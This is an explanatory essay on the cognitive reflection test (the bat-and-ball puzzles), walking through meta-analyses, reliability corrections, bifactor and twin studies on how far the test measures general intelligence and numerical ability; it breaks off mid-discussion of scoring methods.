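# The cognitive reflection test and general intelligence: what the meta-analyses show

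## The cognitive reflection test and what general intelligence means

The cognitive reflection test (CRT) is a set of three short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. Shane Frederick, a decision researcher then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced it in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). The best known is the bat-and-ball problem. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball. The solver has to work out the price of the ball.

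Most people think of 10 cents. Adding up the prices exposes the mistake: if the ball costs 10 cents, then the bat, at a dollar more, costs $1.10, and the pair costs $1.20. The right answer takes a line or two of algebra. Call the price of the ball x. The bat then costs x + 1.00, so

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

which gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

A quick wrong answer like 10 cents is usually called a *lure*, and the other two puzzles have lures as well. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The lure is 100 minutes, but the answer is 5, because each machine takes five minutes to make one widget however many others are running. In the last puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The lure is 24 days,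 but the answer is 47, because the patch doubles from half the lake to the whole lake on the last day.

Frederick had several reasons for thinking that people think of the lure first. Lures dominated the wrong answers. People who solved the bat-and-ball problem had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, and he never saw a crossed-out 5 next to a 10. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier: they guessed that 92 percent of other people would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent. And people did far better on a version in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. (The bagel costs 12.) The algebra is the same in both versions, so weak algebra can't be the whole reason people miss the bat-and-ball problem.

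Some people also stick with the lure when they get a chance to reconsider. Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The formation and revision of intuitions*, report 59 studies with 72,310 people, mostly on this problem. Many of those people kept their answer even when the researchers showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd discusses the paper and notes that nearly half of the online participants stuck with 10 cents after the researchers told them it was wrong.

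### What Frederick wanted to measure

Frederick proposed that the CRT measures "cognitive reflection", the "ability or disposition" to hold back the first answer that comes to mind. Someone who could easily check that answer but usually doesn't bother has the ability but not the disposition. Much of the later argument about the test is about which of the two the scores measure. Frederick didn't choose between them in his 2005 paper, where he also called the CRT a measure of "one type of cognitive ability".

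The definition draws on dual-process theories, which divide thinking into a fast kind and a slow kind. Fast thinking, or System 1, happens by itself and takes almost no effort. Frederick's example is recognising your maths teacher's face. Slow thinking, or System 2, takes effort and concentration, like finding the square root of 19,163 without a calculator. No answer to the square root springs to mind, so there is nothing to resist, but in the CRT puzzles a fast answer comes first and the solver has to distrust it enough to start thinking slowly. On this account, a person who writes "5 cents" has stopped to check the fast answer and corrected it.

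People may not always need to reflect to answer the CRT correctly. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) reviews experiments in which people answer the same problem twice, first immediately, under time pressure or while holding something else in memory, and then with as much time as they like. De Neys reports that people whose final answer is right have often given the same answer on the hurried attempt. Byrd and colleagues had people think aloud during reflection tests and found rates of correct but unreflective answers between about 20 and 80 percent, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem. Meyer and Frederick accept that this happens but doubt that most correct answers come about this way. Either way, a right answer on the CRT is only indirect evidence that the person reflected.

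### General intelligence, fluid intelligence and skill with numbers

The idea of general intelligence, or *g*, comes from the observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904, and Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe how consistently researchers have found it since. The psychologist John Carroll, for instance, re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found that test scores correlated positively in every one. A general component accounted for around 40 percent of people's differences in performance, sometimes more.

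Why this happens is still unknown. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes an old proposal that any two mental tests draw on some of the same basic processes, so their scores would correlate even without a single general ability behind them. For the CRT, it's enough to treat *g* as what different mental tests have in common, whatever the cause.

Deary and colleagues also list the reasons a person does well on any particular test. The person may be generally intelligent, good at that type of test, or good at the specific skills in it. There is also measurement error, which includes having a good day. All of these apply to the CRT, and they are hard to separate with only three questions.

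Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through new problems. Psychologists often measure it with matrix puzzles such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the rule behind an abstract pattern. Crystallised intelligence covers what a person has learned, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. It holds fairly steady into old age, while fluid intelligence declines from young or middle adulthood.

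Two similar terms describe skill with numbers. Numerical ability is the ability to reason with quantities, as measured by aptitude tests; the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, is a rough example. Numeracy is the more practical skill of being comfortable with numbers, percentages and probabilities. Researchers measure it with short questionnaires, which might ask people to turn a risk of 20 in 1,000 into a percentage. Someone who stops to check their answer to a CRT puzzle still needs to be able to do the sum. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, pointed out that the puzzles require numeric ability as well as reflection, and that it was unclear how much each contributed to the test's link with good decisions.

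### Correlation, shared variance and reliability

Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a vocabulary test and, in the same order, 4, 1, 2, 3 and 5 on a maths test. The correlation between the two tests is .40, on a scale where 1 means the scores rise in perfect step, 0 means no linear relation and −1 means one falls in perfect step as the other rises. A correlation of .40 means that people who do better on one test tend to do better on the other, with many exceptions. Here the person with the best vocabulary is also the best at maths, but the person who came last in vocabulary came second in maths.

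Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance that two tests share. Variance measures how spread out scores are, as the average squared distance from the mean. Here .40 × .40 = .16, so the tests share 16 percent of their variance. If you guessed the average maths score for all five people, your squared errors would add up to 10. The best straight-line prediction from their vocabulary scores would cut that total by 16 percent, to 8.4. Two tests need a correlation of about .70 to share half their variance.

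Reliability is the share of the differences in test scores that is not random error. If the variance of a test is 10, and 7 of that comes from lasting differences between people while 3 comes from lucky guesses, slips and tiredness, the reliability is .70. One way to estimate it is to split a test into two halves and see how closely people's scores on the two halves match. Kadlec, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, did this for 14 cognitive tasks with more than 250 people, repeating the random split 1,000 times. They showed how reliability rises with the number of trials. This is a problem for a three-item test, where the only possible scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and one slip loses a third of the marks.

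An unreliable test correlates less with everything. The lucky part of a score has nothing to do with vocabulary or income or any other trait, so it dilutes whatever connection the rest of the score has. Spearman worked out by how much, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives his formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

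If the true correlation between a short test and a long one is .60, and their reliabilities are .60 and .90, the observed correlation would be .60 × √(.60 × .90), or about .44. Researchers can also divide an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities to estimate the correlation between error-free tests, called the corrected correlation. *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* gives an example in which an observed correlation of .50, with reliabilities of .80 and .70, becomes .67. The result depends heavily on the reliabilities used, and underestimating them makes the corrected correlation too high.

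### Frederick's first correlations

Frederick gave the CRT to 3,428 people in 35 studies over 26 months, beginning in January 2003. Most were undergraduates, who earned $8 for filling in a 45-minute questionnaire. Scores were low for puzzles that look so simple, averaging 1.24 out of 3. A third of the people got none right, and 17 percent got all three. Students at MIT averaged 2.18, and those at the University of Toledo averaged 0.57.

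Many of these people also took other tests or reported their scores. The Wonderlic Personnel Test is a 12-minute, 50-question intelligence test that employers, including the National Football League, give to job applicants. The ACT is the other main American college entrance exam. The need for cognition scale is an 18-item questionnaire about how much people like thinking.

| Measure | People | Correlation with the CRT | Shared variance |
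|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderlic | 921 | .43 | 18% |
| SAT, total | 434 | .44 | 19% |
| SAT, maths | 434 | .46 | 21% |
| SAT, verbal | 434 | .24 | 6% |
| ACT | 667 | .46 | 21% |
| Need for cognition | 944 | .22 | 5% |

The CRT shared about a fifth of its variance with the Wonderlic and about the same with the SAT. This doesn't show that the other four-fifths is something other than intelligence, because low shared variance between two imperfect tests is normal. In the same data, the Wonderlic and the SAT correlated only .49 among the 276 people who had scores on both. They therefore shared just 24 percent of their variance, and the same reasoning would imply that most of the SAT has nothing to do with intelligence.

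The sample probably lowered these figures too. Frederick's respondents came largely from selective colleges and were more alike in ability than the general public, and correlations tend to shrink when the people in a sample are similar. The SAT and ACT scores were also self-reported, which adds some error.

The CRT correlated more strongly with the maths section of the SAT (.46) than with the verbal section (.24), while the Wonderlic, a general intelligence test, correlated about equally with both (.40 and .37). Frederick himself thought that mathematical skill and reading comprehension surely help people solve the puzzles.

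Frederick's results also suggest that the CRT may measure something besides intelligence. Men averaged 1.47 on the CRT and women 1.03, although women scored slightly higher on the Wonderlic. The gap remained after he controlled for SAT maths scores, and when women got a puzzle wrong they were more likely than men to give the intuitive wrong answer. He took this as a sign that men are more likely to reflect on their answers. I put less weight on it than he does, because SAT maths scores are a rough control and differences in interest in number puzzles could explain part of the gap.

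The test's correlation with need for cognition is .22, which is weak for a test of reflection. But need for cognition is self-reported, and someone can enjoy thinking and still give the intuitive wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, 10 cents.

This leaves most of the variation in CRT scores unexplained. How much of it comes from reflection, from arithmetic, from measurement error in a three-question test, and from intelligence that the Wonderlic and the SAT measured poorly?

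## The pooled correlation between the test and intelligence

Frederick's correlation of .43 between the CRT and the Wonderlic came from one set of people. Other people, or another intelligence test, would have given a somewhat different figure. Researchers later gave the CRT alongside ability tests dozens of times, and Otero Moral, Salgado Velo and Moscoso Ruibal combined the results in a meta-analysis, *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (2022). They estimate that cognitive reflection and general intelligence would correlate .53 if researchers could measure both without error.

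They compared the CRT with six abilities and skills: general intelligence (which they call cognitive intelligence), numerical ability, verbal ability, mechanical-spatial ability, working memory and numeracy. In mechanical-spatial tests, people picture how an object looks when it turns, or which way a set of gears will move. Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, such as when adding two prices without writing them down. The CRT puzzles could plausibly draw on most of these abilities, since a solver has to read the question carefully, keep the numbers in mind and do the sum.

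The analyses range in size from 3 to 44 samples and from 624 to 20,307 people. Otero Moral and colleagues found that the CRT correlated substantially with all six.

### Finding and choosing the studies

The team has also published two companion meta-analyses of the CRT, which describe its methods in detail. *Criterion Validity of Cognitive Reflection for Predicting Job Performance and Training Proficiency* (Otero, Salgado and Moscoso, 2021) has the same three authors as the intelligence paper, listed under shorter names, and pools the test's correlations with performance at work and in training. *Sex Differences in Cognitive Reflection* (Otero, Martínez and colleagues, 2024) compares men's scores with women's. Both searches begin in September 2005, around the time Frederick's paper came out, and end in December 2019 or January 2020. Both found 95 records in databases and another 300 by other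 means, so they were almost certainly a single search. The team had already submitted the intelligence paper when the 2021 paper appeared, so the intelligence paper very probably drew on the same 395 records.

The team searched ERIC, an index of education research, and Google Scholar for "Cognitive Reflection" and "Cognitive Reflection Test". They then went through more than a dozen journals article by article, checked the reference lists of the papers they had found, and wrote to researchers for new studies and missing figures.

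Ninety-five is a very small yield for Google Scholar, given that the team counted over 38,000 Google entries for the test, and the companion papers don't explain how the search came down to so few. The journals the team read through are mostly about economics, decision-making and reasoning. They don't include *Intelligence*, which later published the 2022 paper, or *Personality and Individual Differences*, though both are likely places to publish a study of the CRT and IQ. The reference lists would have caught some of the studies the journal search missed. It's hard to say which way any missing studies would push the average. In many papers the correlation between the CRT and intelligence is a side result, so authors have had little reason to hide a weak one.

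The team defined reflection tests broadly. It included Frederick's three puzzles, longer tests that add new items to his or use only new ones, and verbal tests, which have lures like the CRT's but require no calculation.

Sorting the ability tests takes more judgement. Otero and Alonso (2023), in *Cognitive reflection test*, describe the main result as the relationship with "general mental ability", personnel psychologists' usual term for the overall score on a broad test like the Wonderlic. Some tests could go in more than one group. Many researchers treat the SAT as a rough intelligence test, but in the 2021 paper Otero and colleagues counted knowledge tests for admission to courses as a measure of success in training. A pooled correlation with "intelligence" depends partly on such decisions.

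### From many correlations to one

Many studies report several correlations for the same people. If 500 students take both the three-item CRT and a longer version, each test will have its own correlation with their intelligence scores. Including both in the average would count those students twice, so the team takes one correlation per sample. In the companion papers, it prefers the three-item test whenever a study used more than one version, so the pooled figures mostly reflect Frederick's original puzzles. In the analysis of sex differences, for example, the three-item test was used for 89 of the 112 samples and about 90 percent of the people.

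To average the correlations, the team then multiplies each one by the number of people in its sample, adds the results, and divides by the total number of people. This gives larger samples more weight, which is sensible because correlations from small samples vary more by chance. A correlation from 36 people can easily be .3 too high or too low, while one from 475 people will rarely be off by more than .1.

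The job performance data show how much the choice of test can matter. They come from seven samples totaling 1,508 people, and three of the samples took both the three-item CRT and a longer test. In the largest sample, with 475 people, the three-item test correlated .30 with performance and a 13-item test .34. Using the three-item results, as Otero and colleagues' stated rule requires, gives a weighted average of .25. They report .28, the figure you get by using the longer tests instead. This looks like a small slip, which readers can catch only because the 2021 paper lists every sample.

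The last step is to correct the average for measurement error. This correction makes the study a psychometric meta-analysis, a method that the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter developed for research on hiring. Ideally the team would correct each correlation with the reliabilities of the tests in that study, but most studies don't report them, so the team collects the available reliabilities and uses their average and spread to correct the pooled result. For the three-item CRT, the 2024 paper has 46 reliabilities, which average .68 and range from .43 to .80.

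In the job performance analysis, correcting for error in the measures of performance raised the average correlation from .28 to .31, and correcting for error in the reflection tests raised it to .36. The .53 in the intelligence analysis comes from the same kind of correction. If the reflection test has a reliability of .68 and the intelligence tests have one of about .90, which is typical of a good long test, a correlation of about .41 between actual scores would become .53 after correction. This is a rough reconstruction, but .41 is close to the .43 and .44 that Frederick found with the Wonderlic and the SAT. Most of the difference between Frederick's figures and the pooled one therefore seems to come from the correction, and the raw correlation across dozens of studies is about the same as his.

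### The published figures

The team has consistently given .53 as the correlation between the test and general intelligence. Otero and colleagues used this figure in May 2021, taking it from their submitted manuscript. Otero and Alonso repeated it in January 2023, after the meta-analysis was published, and called it the best estimate of the relationship. The 2024 paper reports correlations of .53 to .79 between reflection and tests of cognitive abilities, and the bottom of that range matches the earlier figure.

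The correlation with numerical ability is less certain. Otero and Alonso report .54, but the 2024 paper reports .62. One of these figures may come from an early draft, and the later one is perhaps more reliable. At .54, the CRT correlates about equally with numerical ability and general intelligence, as you might expect if it's simply a short intelligence test. At .62, it shares 38 percent of its variance with numerical ability and 28 percent with general intelligence, which makes it look more like a maths test.

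The very high correlation of .79 at the top of the range is also hard to interpret, because the 2024 paper cites three works for the range without specifying which ability the figure belongs to. Numeracy is the obvious candidate, since numeracy questionnaires contain short word problems much like the CRT's. If .53 is the figure for general intelligence, every other ability in the range is at least as closely related to the CRT. This is a little surprising, since general intelligence is supposed to be what all the abilities have in common. Part of the explanation could be that there were few studies for some abilities, or that the correction raises correlations more when the tests are short and unreliable.

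With 624 people, the smallest number in any of the analyses, a correlation of about .4 has a margin of error from chance alone of roughly .07 in either direction. With 20,307 people, the margin is about .01. These margins assume that every sample estimates the same true correlation. If the studies differ, the real uncertainty is larger, so a pooled correlation based on a very large number of people can look more exact than it is. In the job performance analysis, the margin around the corrected correlation of .36 would be about .06 if all seven samples had the same true value, but Otero and colleagues report an interval of .26 to .46, a margin of .10.

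The 2022 paper also builds a statistical model from the pooled correlations, in which general intelligence and numerical ability together account for 69 percent of the variance in cognitive reflection. General intelligence alone, with a correlation of .53, would account for 28 percent.

### What a correlation of .53 means for individuals

Suppose that reflection and intelligence both follow a bell curve and are equally closely related at every level. With a correlation of .53, about 45 of every 100 people in the top fifth for reflection would also be in the top fifth for intelligence, compared with 20 if the two were unrelated. About 80 of the 100 would be above average in intelligence, and 3 or 4 would be in the bottom fifth.

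IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone one standard deviation above average in reflection, which puts them ahead of about 84 percent of people, would have an expected IQ of 108. But about a third of people with that level of reflection would have an IQ below 95 or above 121. Knowing how reflective someone is narrows the range of likely IQs only a little, reducing the standard deviation from 15 points to 12.7.

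The relationship is much clearer in group averages. People in the top fifth for reflection would have an average IQ of about 111, and those in the bottom fifth about 89. Researchers who compare people with high and low CRT scores are therefore also comparing people who differ in intelligence, so they can't assume that a difference in decisions comes from reflection.

All these numbers are for error-free measures. The table shows how much lower the overlap is for real scores, under the same bell-curve assumptions.

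| Correlation | What it stands for | Shared variance | People in the top fifth on one measure who are also in the top fifth on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | 0% | 20 in 100 |
| .41 | General intelligence, actual scores (rough reconstruction) | 17% | 39 in 100 |
| .53 | General intelligence, corrected | 28% | 45 in 100 |
| .62 | Numerical ability, corrected (the higher figure) | 38% | 51 in 100 |
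| .79 | Top of the team's range for ability tests | 62% | 64 in 100 |

The three-item CRT has only four possible scores, though, so its results don't resemble a bell curve. Otero and Alonso cite a meta-analysis of CRT scores by Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues, in which 61 percent of people got none or one of the puzzles right and 18 percent got all three. The top fifth on the CRT is therefore roughly everyone with a perfect score, and the test can't distinguish among them. Employers who relied on the CRT alone to hire the most intelligent fifth of applicants would miss most of them.

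Otero and colleagues (2021) are more enthusiastic about using the test in practice. They suggest that employers could use it when an intelligence test isn't possible, though they add that it doesn't replace one. That may be reasonable for predicting performance, but a correlation of .53 is too low to estimate a particular person's intelligence, and the correlation between actual scores is even lower, at about .41.

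### One team's estimate

No other team appears to have pooled the CRT's correlations with intelligence, though there are several meta-analyses of related questions. Brañas-Garza and colleagues looked at how people score on the test and what affects their scores. The 2024 paper lists four earlier meta-analyses of the difference between men's and women's scores.

The nearest comparison is with questionnaires that ask people how much they enjoy thinking and intellectual activity. Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of these traits in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*. The traits correlated .23 with general intelligence across 8,479 people, and the correlation was .18 for fluid intelligence and .26 for crystallised intelligence. The CRT is much more closely related to intelligence than these questionnaires are,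 even using the rough figure of .41 for actual scores. That could be because the CRT is partly an ability test, or because people are poor judges of how much they like to think.

It would be useful for another group to repeat the analysis of the CRT and intelligence. The .53 depends on the team's choices about which studies to include, which tests measure intelligence and which reliabilities to use for the correction, and others might reasonably choose differently. The team also produces some of the data it pools. In the job performance analysis, nearly half of the 1,508 people came from its own studies, 475 from Otero's doctoral thesis and 245 from a study by Lado, Otero and Salgado. Its share of the intelligence data is probably smaller, because that analysis covers more studies. Nothing suggests that the team's samples give unusually high correlations. In the study by Lado and colleagues,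 the three-item CRT correlated just .01 with job performance.

The pooled studies are also getting old. If the search ended when the companion searches did, it includes nothing from the past six years, and the way researchers use the test has changed since then. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, chose a seven-item version because the original has low reliability and is so widely used that many people have seen it before. Someone who remembers that the ball costs 5 cents will get the answer right without being especially reflective or intelligent, which should weaken the test's correlation with both.

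A longer test can give correlations well above the pooled estimates. Tolomeo, Ceraudo and colleagues (2026), in *Italian adaptation and validation of the International Cognitive Ability Resource 16*, gave 486 Italian adults a six-item CRT and a 16-item intelligence test covering verbal reasoning, number and letter series, matrix puzzles and mental rotation. The scores correlated at .62. In a statistical model that separates the underlying abilities from measurement error, the correlation was .81 (95 percent confidence interval .75 to .86).

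This is only one study, and its sample was an unusual group of volunteers, mostly students and young adults, who took the tests online without supervision. People who weren't paying attention would have done badly on both tests, and people who looked up the answers would have done well on both, so either could have raised the correlation. The CRT was also especially closely related to the verbal reasoning items (.92 in the model), and Tolomeo and colleagues warn against treating it as a pure measure of general intelligence. They suggest that the two tests may also share some more specific skills.

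## The view that the test measures intelligence and numerical ability

One explanation for the overlap between the CRT and intelligence is that the CRT is itself a short intelligence test with a lot of arithmetic. On this view, reasoning and numerical ability fully explain why some people answer 5 cents to the bat-and-ball problem. They may stop and check, but checking comes easily to people with those abilities and isn't a separate trait. Otero Moral and colleagues hold this view. They found no evidence of a separate reflection factor once they had accounted for general intelligence and numerical ability. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*.

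Supporters of the intelligence view accept that the puzzles have lures and that some people fall for them more than others, but they expect those people to score lower on ability tests in general. If they are right, two tests with lures should correlate with each other only as much as you'd expect from their links with intelligence and numerical ability. If the tests correlate more than that, they share something else, and a tendency to reflect is an obvious candidate.

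### How a bifactor model looks for a separate trait

Researchers can check this with a bifactor model, which divides the differences in scores on each test into three parts: what all the tests in the set have in common, what only a few of them share, and what is left over, including random error. The shared parts are *latent factors*. Researchers can't observe them directly, so they infer them from the correlations among the tests.

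Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, fitted such a model to the scores of 331 adults on ten tests of fluid intelligence, working memory and attention, and on some reasoning problems. None of these problems came from the CRT, but they also have tempting wrong answers. In one, people read a description of a woman called Linda who sounds like a feminist, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many commit the conjunction fallacy by choosing the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In the base-rate problems, someone draws a person at random from, say, 996 women and 4 men, and the description sounds like a man, but the person is still more likely to be a woman. In the Wason selection task, people pick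 which cards to turn over to test a rule about what is printed on them.

A test's *loading* on a factor in this model is its correlation with that factor. The conjunction problems load .45 on the general factor, and the base-rate problems load .31. If general ability were all that the two sets of problems shared, they would correlate .45 × .31 = .14. They correlate .49, which is .35 higher. The model accounts for this difference with a second factor that only the reasoning problems load on. Their loadings on that factor are .73 and .48, and .73 × .48 = .35.

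| Problems | Loading on the general factor | Loading on the separate factor | Variance from general ability | Variance from the separate factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | .45 | .73 | 20% | 53% |
| Base-rate | .31 | .48 | 10% | 23% |
| Wason selection | .20 | .27 | 4% | 7% |

So these problems share something that the ability tests don't measure, though it may not be reflection. The conjunction and base-rate problems both require a little knowledge of probability and ask people to pick the more likely of two options. The Wason task has neither feature, and it loads much less strongly on the separate factor. Burgoyne and colleagues left out a fourth task, on estimating probabilities from test results, because people who did well on the other problems did worse on it.

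Grimm and Richter (2024) gave 299 people four kinds of problem, including cognitive reflection problems, and their bifactor analysis supported a general factor of rational thinking alongside narrower ones. Intelligence probably helps with all four kinds, so both sides of the debate would expect them to share a factor.

The calculation also shows why a separate factor needs several tests. Two tests give one gap from which to find two loadings, so a gap of .35 could come from .73 × .48, .59 × .59 or .90 × .39. Three tests give three gaps for three loadings, so the loadings can be calculated. A single test gives no gap, because a gap is a surplus in the correlation between two tests. Anything specific to that test ends up in the leftover part, mixed with random error.

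### The missing reflection factor

Otero Moral and colleagues ran their bifactor analysis on pooled correlations. A general factor accounted for most of the variance in cognitive reflection, and a narrower numerical factor accounted for some of the rest. They got similar results for the ordinary CRT and for verbal reflection tests.

This suggests that they analysed the two kinds of test separately, with only one reflection score each time. If so, the analysis can show how much reflection scores overlap with the other abilities, but it couldn't have found a reflection factor even if one exists. Analysing both kinds of test together would help only a little, because two measures are too few to identify a factor reliably.

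The numerical factor is presumably based on the tests that involve numbers, namely numerical ability tests, numeracy questionnaires and the CRT itself. It would then include anything these tests share beyond general intelligence, such as a habit of checking one's answers, if people with that habit do better on all of them. Oddly, verbal reflection tests gave a similar result, although they require no arithmetic. The factor may be broader than its name suggests, or there may have been too few verbal studies to tell.

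Sobkow, Olszewska and Sirota make the latter point in *The Factor Structure of Cognitive Reflection, Numeracy, and Fluid intelligence*, and they urge caution because the meta-analysis included so few studies of verbal tests.

Another weakness is that the team combined correlations from different studies. The number of samples varies so much from one analysis to the next that the correlations must come largely from different people. The correlation between reflection and numeracy might come from students, for example, and the one between numerical and verbal ability from job applicants. Correlations combined this way can be impossible in any single group. If test A correlates .80 with test B, and B correlates .80 with test C, then A and C must correlate at least .28 in any one group, but averages from separate studies can break that rule. This doesn't bias the result in a particular direction,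 but it makes conclusions about small effects, such as the apparent absence of a minor factor, harder to trust.

Sobkow and colleagues' own study avoids both problems. They gave the same 583 Polish adults a verbal reflection test, a six-item CRT, a short numeracy test and some matrix puzzles, and they analysed the individual items, so each test contributed several measures. The numeracy test has no lures. The CRT items should group with the verbal reflection questions if the CRT mainly measures reflection, and with the numeracy questions if it mainly measures skill with numbers.

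The CRT items grouped with the numeracy questions. A model that combined those two tests into one factor fitted the data as well as a model that kept all four tests separate, while a model that combined the ordinary and verbal reflection tests fitted worse. This is good evidence that the ordinary CRT draws heavily on numerical ability. But a model with one general factor also fitted worse, and the verbal reflection items formed their own factor.

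That factor could be reflection, or it could partly be language skill, since the battery had no vocabulary test. The measure of fluid intelligence was also weak, with only four matrix puzzles and a reliability of .49.

### Where the 69 percent comes from

Otero Moral and colleagues estimate that general intelligence and numerical ability account for 69 percent of the variance in reflection. Their estimate comes from a path model, a set of regression equations drawn as a diagram with arrows. Some arrows run directly from the two abilities to reflection. Others go through numeracy, on the theory that able people become more comfortable with percentages and probabilities, which helps them with the puzzles. The size of an indirect effect is the product of the effects along its route. If intelligence had an effect of .50 on numeracy, and numeracy had an effect of .60 on reflection, the indirect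 effect would be .30.

The direction of the arrows is an assumption. People who check their work might learn more mathematics at school and so become more numerate, and a model with that arrow reversed could fit the correlations equally well.

The 69 percent is also higher than the team's published correlations seem to allow. When two abilities predict a score, the share of variance they explain together is

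(r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each ability with the score, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two abilities. The subtraction is there because the abilities overlap, and what they share should count only once. Take the published correlations of .53 for general intelligence and .62 for numerical ability, and assume that the two abilities correlate .60 with each other. The top line is then .28 + .38 − .39 = .27, the bottom line is .64, and the abilities explain about 42 percent of the variance in reflection. With the lower published figure for numerical ability, .54, they explain about 36 percent.

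Changing the assumed overlap doesn't help this view much. If intelligence and numerical ability correlate .50, they explain 45 percent of the variance in test scores, and if they correlate .70, they explain 40 percent. Even if they didn't overlap at all, they would explain only 67 percent.

Numeracy is the most likely source of the rest. If the 69 percent comes from the equation that includes numeracy as a predictor, it isn't the share that intelligence and numerical ability explain by themselves. If the .79 at the top of the team's range is the correlation for numeracy, numeracy alone would explain 62 percent of the variance. If numeracy also correlates .50 with intelligence and .60 with numerical ability, all three together would explain about 66 percent, which is close to the team's figure. The team may also have used somewhat higher correlations in the path model than those it quotes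 elsewhere.

If numeracy accounts for the rest, the 69 percent is weaker support for the intelligence view, because numeracy tests and the CRT are so alike. Sinayev and Peters point out that a common eight-question numeracy scale includes two CRT questions, so a study that uses the whole scale is partly correlating the CRT with itself.

The model also leaves 31 percent of the variance unexplained, or 58 percent if we use the lower estimate of what it explains. Random error shouldn't be part of this, because the pooled correlations are already corrected for it, so the unexplained variance should come from something real. That could be reflection, but it could also be familiarity with such puzzles or interest in them.

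### Many abilities in one group of people

In *What is the CRT?*, Welsh (2022) gave 301 students, graduates and members of the public a seven-item reflection test made up of Frederick's three puzzles and four newer ones that need no calculation. Welsh also measured the same participants' personality, decision-making styles, attention and eight broad abilities, using three tasks for most of the abilities.

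The CRT correlated .63 with fluid intelligence, .47 with quantitative ability, .43 with visual-spatial ability and .41 with crystallised ability. Its correlations with memory and speed were between .25 and .30. Personality and decision styles had much weaker correlations with the test. The strongest of the decision styles, a questionnaire about openness to other views, correlated .27 and added nothing to the prediction once the other measures were included.

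Welsh then had a computer choose the best predictors one at a time. It chose fluid, crystallised and quantitative ability first, then two measures of attention (how quickly people responded when they made mistakes, and how well they ignored distractions). The attention measures added only about 3 percentage points to the variance explained. The full model, which also included two minor personality traits, explained about 49 percent, so the three abilities alone explained around 44 percent.

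That is a lot for a short test. Glöckner and Jekel found a reliability of .70 for their seven-item CRT. If Welsh's test was about as reliable, the three abilities accounted for roughly 62 percent of the variance that wasn't random error. Glöckner and Jekel also found a correlation of .62 between their CRT and a 16-item intelligence test, the same as in the Italian study by Tolomeo and colleagues. Both studies used longer reflection tests, and their uncorrected correlations were well above .41.

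Welsh's results support the intelligence part of the view better than the numerical part. Fluid intelligence was a considerably better predictor than quantitative ability, whereas numerical ability was ahead on the higher of the pooled figures. The choice of tests may explain the difference, since four of the seven puzzles involve no calculation and Welsh's measure of quantitative ability includes a questionnaire on which people rate their own skill with numbers.

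The attention measures are harder to interpret. Welsh connects ignoring distractions with what Frederick meant by reflection, which seems reasonable, but it may also be part of intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of .93 between fluid intelligence and their factor for controlling attention, and they could separate the two statistically only after dropping one of the attention tasks. Welsh also used a computer to select from dozens of predictors, with complete data for only 226 people, so the small effects at the end of the list could easily be due to chance.

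If the CRT measured an inherited habit of reflecting that was separate from intelligence, identical twins would be more alike on it than their similar intelligence could explain. The psychologist Timothy Bates tested this with twins in *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*. A model in which reflection came entirely under general intelligence fitted the data better than one in which the two were separate, or one in which they overlapped but reflection had a component of its own.

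*Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes Bates's data from 1,570 twins in Australia, who took tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning, and letter and number patterns, along with a CRT of only a few questions. Bates told Dolan that the CRT is "a great little IQ test" and that cognitive ability explained nearly all of cognitive irrationality.

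"Nearly all" may be too strong. In an intelligence-testing forum thread titled *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, readers discussing the paper's path diagram report that the CRT has a loading of .70 on the general factor and a genetic correlation of .93 with it. The genetic influences on the two therefore seem to be almost the same. But a loading of .70 means that general intelligence accounts for 49 percent of the differences in CRT scores. If the test's reliability was .68, the average for the three-item version, that is about 72 percent of the differences that aren't random error. That leaves more than a quarter of them unexplained by general intelligence, and much of this remainder would have to come from experiences that twins don't share.

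Bates appears to disagree with Burgoyne and colleagues about whether rationality is separate from intelligence, but Bates measured rationality with the CRT alone, while Burgoyne and colleagues used only other problems. Both could be right about the tests they used.

### Reflection or calculation

Sinayev and Peters put more weight on numerical ability than on general intelligence. They noticed that the usual way of scoring the CRT, counting right answers, loses information. Someone who misses the bat-and-ball problem may have answered 10 cents, or may have avoided that intuitive answer and then made an arithmetic mistake.

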